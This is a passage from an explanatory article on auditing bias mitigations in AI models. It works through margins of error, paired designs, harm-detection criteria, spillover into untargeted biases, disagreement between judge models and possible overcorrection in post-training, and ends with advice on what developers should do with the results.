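The mitigation closed the group gap but doubled the disclosure gap. The last two rows break down the 5-point increase in the disclosure gap. Two of those points also appear for the teacher, so they seem to come from disclosing anything personal. The other three are specific to identity.

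In the top rows, answer quality stayed the same for teachers but improved for users who disclosed nothing. Scores fell sharply for people with identity A and rose by one point for people with identity B, so these two groups became equal almost entirely because A's answers got worse.

Some of these changes could be chance. If a share *p* of *n* independent requests gets a good answer, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The change in the disclosure gap combines six such shares. A and B each count for half in the average, so their variances count for a quarter:

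[0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18 + ¼(0.79 × 0.21 + 0.71 × 0.29 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.28)] / 1,000 ≈ 0.00050.

The square root is about 2.2 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.4 points. The interval for the change in the disclosure gap is therefore −9.4 to −0.6 points, which excludes zero. The identity-specific part has about the same margin, so its interval is −7.4 to +1.4 points, which includes zero. These results show that the disclosure gap grew, but not whether identity itself contributed.

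With independent samples, the developer would need about 4,500 requests per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change.

### Reusing the same requests

An easier way to narrow the margin of error is to use the same 1,000 requests in every condition, before and after the mitigation. Some requests are harder than others in any version, so if each condition has its own sample, one may get more of the hard requests by chance, and the margin has to allow for that. Using the same requests cancels out this source of error.

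For each request, the auditor calculates how much its own gap changed, *d*. The margin is then

1.96 × (standard deviation of *d*) / √*n*.

This helps more when the results for the same request are more strongly correlated. If every pair of conditions has a correlation of ρ, the margin is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.6, it falls from 4.4 points to 2.8, and the 3-point identity-specific change becomes just detectable. With ρ = 0.3, it falls only to 3.7, which is still too wide to detect that change.

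The calculation is even simpler for one group. Suppose that, after the mitigation, 100 of A's 1,000 requests went from a good answer to a bad one and 30 went from bad to good. The 870 unchanged requests give no evidence about the direction of the effect. The net loss is still 7 points, but its margin of error is 2.2 points instead of the 3.8 for independent samples. Arcuschin and colleagues used a test of this kind, McNemar's test, which compares the number of decisions that flipped in each direction.

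Results from five wordings of the same request are not independent, so auditors should average them for each request or treat them as a cluster. Otherwise, the margin of error will look narrower than it is.

The requests also have to be the same in every condition. Vohra and Ravikiran tested reworded instructions on a subset of job applications, and at first the new wording seemed to put Black candidates 0.32 rating points behind white candidates. But the Black candidates in that subset had weaker applications. When the researchers compared candidates with the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

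### When the audit finds nothing

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that disclosure is safe. In the worked example, the range for the identity-specific change includes zero, but it also includes a loss of seven points.

Auditors can deliberately introduce a loss to check whether their test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by shifting some of the triage rankings by a known amount. When they introduced a disadvantage of 0.50 places, the audit measured 0.48. When they introduced one of 0.10, it measured 0.08, but the uncertainty range included zero, so the audit could not reliably detect effects that small. For a chatbot, auditors could replace 3% of the good answers in one condition with bad ones and check whether the analysis detects the difference.

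Testers should also decide in advance how large a loss to tolerate. For the ranking test, Vohra and Ravikiran set a limit of 0.067 places, the largest penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. After adding more data on hiring, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 places for Black candidates. They couldn't rule out one of 0.067 places in lending or triage, though they hadn't detected one either.

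Auditors can also easily mistake chance differences for a new asymmetry. With five scores and 12 identities, there are 60 comparisons, and about three would look significant at the 5% level even if the mitigation did nothing. Auditors should pick one main comparison beforehand and correct the rest for multiple comparisons.

### An early test for harm

*Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) proposed an earlier set of rules, *xGAP-Debias*, for catching mitigations that achieve equality by harming a group. The group that did worse beforehand must not lose any performance, and the gap must shrink substantially. A stricter version also requires that the other group lose no performance.

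The table shows the share of women and men whose profession a classifier guessed correctly from short biographies, under each of four existing mitigations. The gap is larger than the difference between those two shares because it combines the differences within each of 28 professions, which partly cancel out in the overall figures.

| Mitigation | Gap | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
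| Equality of opportunity | 12.0 | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Nullspace projection | 12.1 | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 14.2 | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 15.6 | 80.6% | 78.7% |

The two mitigations that reduced the gap most also made the classifier worse for both women and men. With equality of opportunity, each group lost about seven points. The other two did little harm, but one of them, decoupled classifiers, barely changed the gap. Zhu and colleagues also applied the rules to each profession separately, and no mitigation passed in more than half of the professions.

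The mitigation in the worked example would pass the basic version, since B's score rose from 71% to 72% and the gap between A and B disappeared. It would fail the stricter version because A's score fell. The stricter version can still miss a growing disclosure gap. If A had stayed at 79%, B had risen to 79% and users who disclosed nothing had risen from 80% to 90%, no group's score would have fallen, but the disclosure gap would have grown from −5 to −11. This is much less serious than a mitigation that makes answers worse, but it gives users a new reason to hide who they are, so an audit should report it.

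### Spillover into other kinds of bias

A mitigation for one kind of bias can affect another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four techniques on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two techniques subtract a pattern linked to the bias from the model's internal activity, one edits the model's weights, and one adds an instruction. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four.

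They used StereoSet, a collection of sentences with three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English, the opposite one is that he went to college and teaches, and the third is an irrelevant remark about dogs. The overall score is

*L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50,

where *L* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A perfect model has *L* = 100 and *S* = 50, and scores 100.

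The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks. When the target was race, for instance, the average score fell by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession.

The score can fall even when stereotyping decreases, so the 31.5% figure doesn't mean that stereotyping increased in that share of the checks. A model that goes from *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 to *L* = 70 and *S* = 50 has lost its preference for stereotypes, but its score falls from 72 to 70 because it now makes less sense. Some of the damage was to the models' general ability, especially in the smaller models. The largest effects, good and bad, were on religion, but those results are also the noisiest because StereoSet has only 78 usable examples for religion.

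The study is good evidence that developers should check biases they didn't target. But its sentences describe third parties, so it doesn't measure whether debiasing penalizes users who disclose their identity.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares the hiring decisions of pretrained and post-trained models and estimates that post-training shifted them slightly in favour of Black candidates (by 0.015) and women (0.011), but more strongly against people over 40 (0.036). An audit limited to race and gender would have missed the largest of these shifts. An audit of a mitigation for religious bias should therefore also include users who disclose their age, gender or a disability.

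### Evaluators that disagree

Language models usually do the scoring in such audits, and they can disagree about whether a mitigation worked. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) tested ways of rewriting AI-written messages about climate change to make those aimed at men and women, or at different age groups, more alike in style.

The rewrites were meant to narrow the gap on an index that counts words for agency, certainty and commands. The simplest method, which swaps words by fixed rules, cut the average gap between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309. Two language models that had no part in the rewriting, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B, then rated how much each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, forcefulness and warmth. By both models' ratings, the differences grew, by 0.05 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 3. Two other methods, which used a language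 model to rewrite the messages, had the same result. These increases are small, but a developer who reported only the index would have missed them and claimed a large improvement.

Islam also tested a method that accepts a rewrite only if a third model rates it as an improvement. By Olmo's ratings, this clearly reduced the differences in style between messages for men and women. By Gemma's ratings, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. Depending on the type of rating, the two judges gave the same pair the same score only 25% to 69% of the time, and Olmo's average was up to 0.78 points higher.

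Using the same judge for every condition removes the effect of constant differences in strictness between judges. If one judge marks every answer 10 points lower than another, the disclosure gap is the same with both, but the group scores differ, so auditors should never compare one judge's "before" scores with another's "after" scores. Scoring accuracy against a fixed list of correct facts also helps.

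A judge model that is harsher only when it sees "I'm Muslim" is a bigger problem than one that is harsh on every answer, because its bias would look like a disclosure gap in the model being tested. Auditors can hide the disclosure when the judge scores accuracy and tone, and reveal it when the judge scores how well the answer uses relevant identity information. Hiding it won't fully work if the answer mentions the user's religion, so people should also check a sample from every condition. The study by Islam included a human check, but with only one annotator, whose ratings agreed weakly to modestly with the models' ratings.

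### Biases that favour women and minorities

A mitigation can also overshoot, so that the group that used to do worse now does better than the other. An audit that measures only the size of the gap between groups, and not its direction, could miss this.

Arcuschin and colleagues found many biases in favour of women and minorities. They looked for attributes that influenced a model's decisions but rarely appeared as reasons in its explanations. They used a language model to suggest attributes that might matter, based on 30 applications for each task. They then varied each attribute in hundreds or thousands of applications and kept those that changed decisions significantly but appeared in no more than 30% of the explanations for the changed decisions.

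Across six models, all 22 detected gender biases favoured women, and all 21 detected racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. In hiring, these attributes typically changed the models' acceptance rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. The counts overstate the independent evidence, because different ways of signalling gender, such as changing a name or a pronoun, counted separately. The hiring test also covered only software engineering. But the direction was the same in models from several companies, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it.

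The researchers hypothesize that safety training may have overcorrected. They propose testing this by comparing models before and after post-training, or by varying the occupation to see whether women have an advantage in both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made the first of these comparisons with ten pairs of models. Post-training raised women's chances of selection relative to men's by about 11%, and Black candidates' relative to white candidates' by about 8%. It lowered disabled candidates' chances relative to others' by about 5%.

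This suggests that the advantages arise in post-training, but it doesn't establish that overcorrection causes them. The pretrained models hardly responded to anything in the applications, including qualifications. Post-training more than tripled the weight they gave to qualifications, so the demographic effects may have grown partly because the models had started to use the applications. Overcorrection also doesn't explain why disabled candidates did worse. A cleaner test would post-train two copies of a model, one with the material meant to reduce bias and one without.

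These tests compare groups of applicants with each other, so they can't measure a disclosure gap among users.

### What to do with the results

If every identity scores lower than the no-disclosure condition on requests where identity is irrelevant, the developer should switch the reference to the no-disclosure condition and train toward its answers, as long as those answers are good. In the worked example, the target for both A and B would then be 82%. Using the teacher as the reference would set the target at 80% and keep the two-point gap for everyone who says something personal.

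If answers to the deposit question stay good but the woman with the hijab no longer hears about religious accommodation, the developer should limit the mitigation to requests where identity is irrelevant. If the mitigation is applied in training, the labels from the first step are enough to do this. If it edits or filters live requests, a program has to determine which identities are relevant, and auditors need to check it for mistakes too.

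A developer should withdraw a mitigation when it does clear harm without a clear benefit, or when changing its reference or scope doesn't remove the harm. The mitigation in the worked example should not stay in use as it is. Even with independent samples, A's loss of 7 points is well outside its margin of 3.8, while B's gain of 1 point is well inside its margin of 4. Withdrawing the mitigation would bring back the 8-point gap between A and B, so the developer would still have to find a way to improve B's answers.

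Some results call for none of these. If the disclosure gap was −5 both before and after, the mitigation didn't cause it, so the developer can keep the mitigation and look for the cause elsewhere, perhaps in the pretraining data or an earlier stage of post-training. If the margin is too wide to tell, as with the identity-specific part of the worked example, the developer should test more requests before release. After revising a mitigation, the developer should repeat the whole audit, including for the identities the mitigation wasn't meant to affect.
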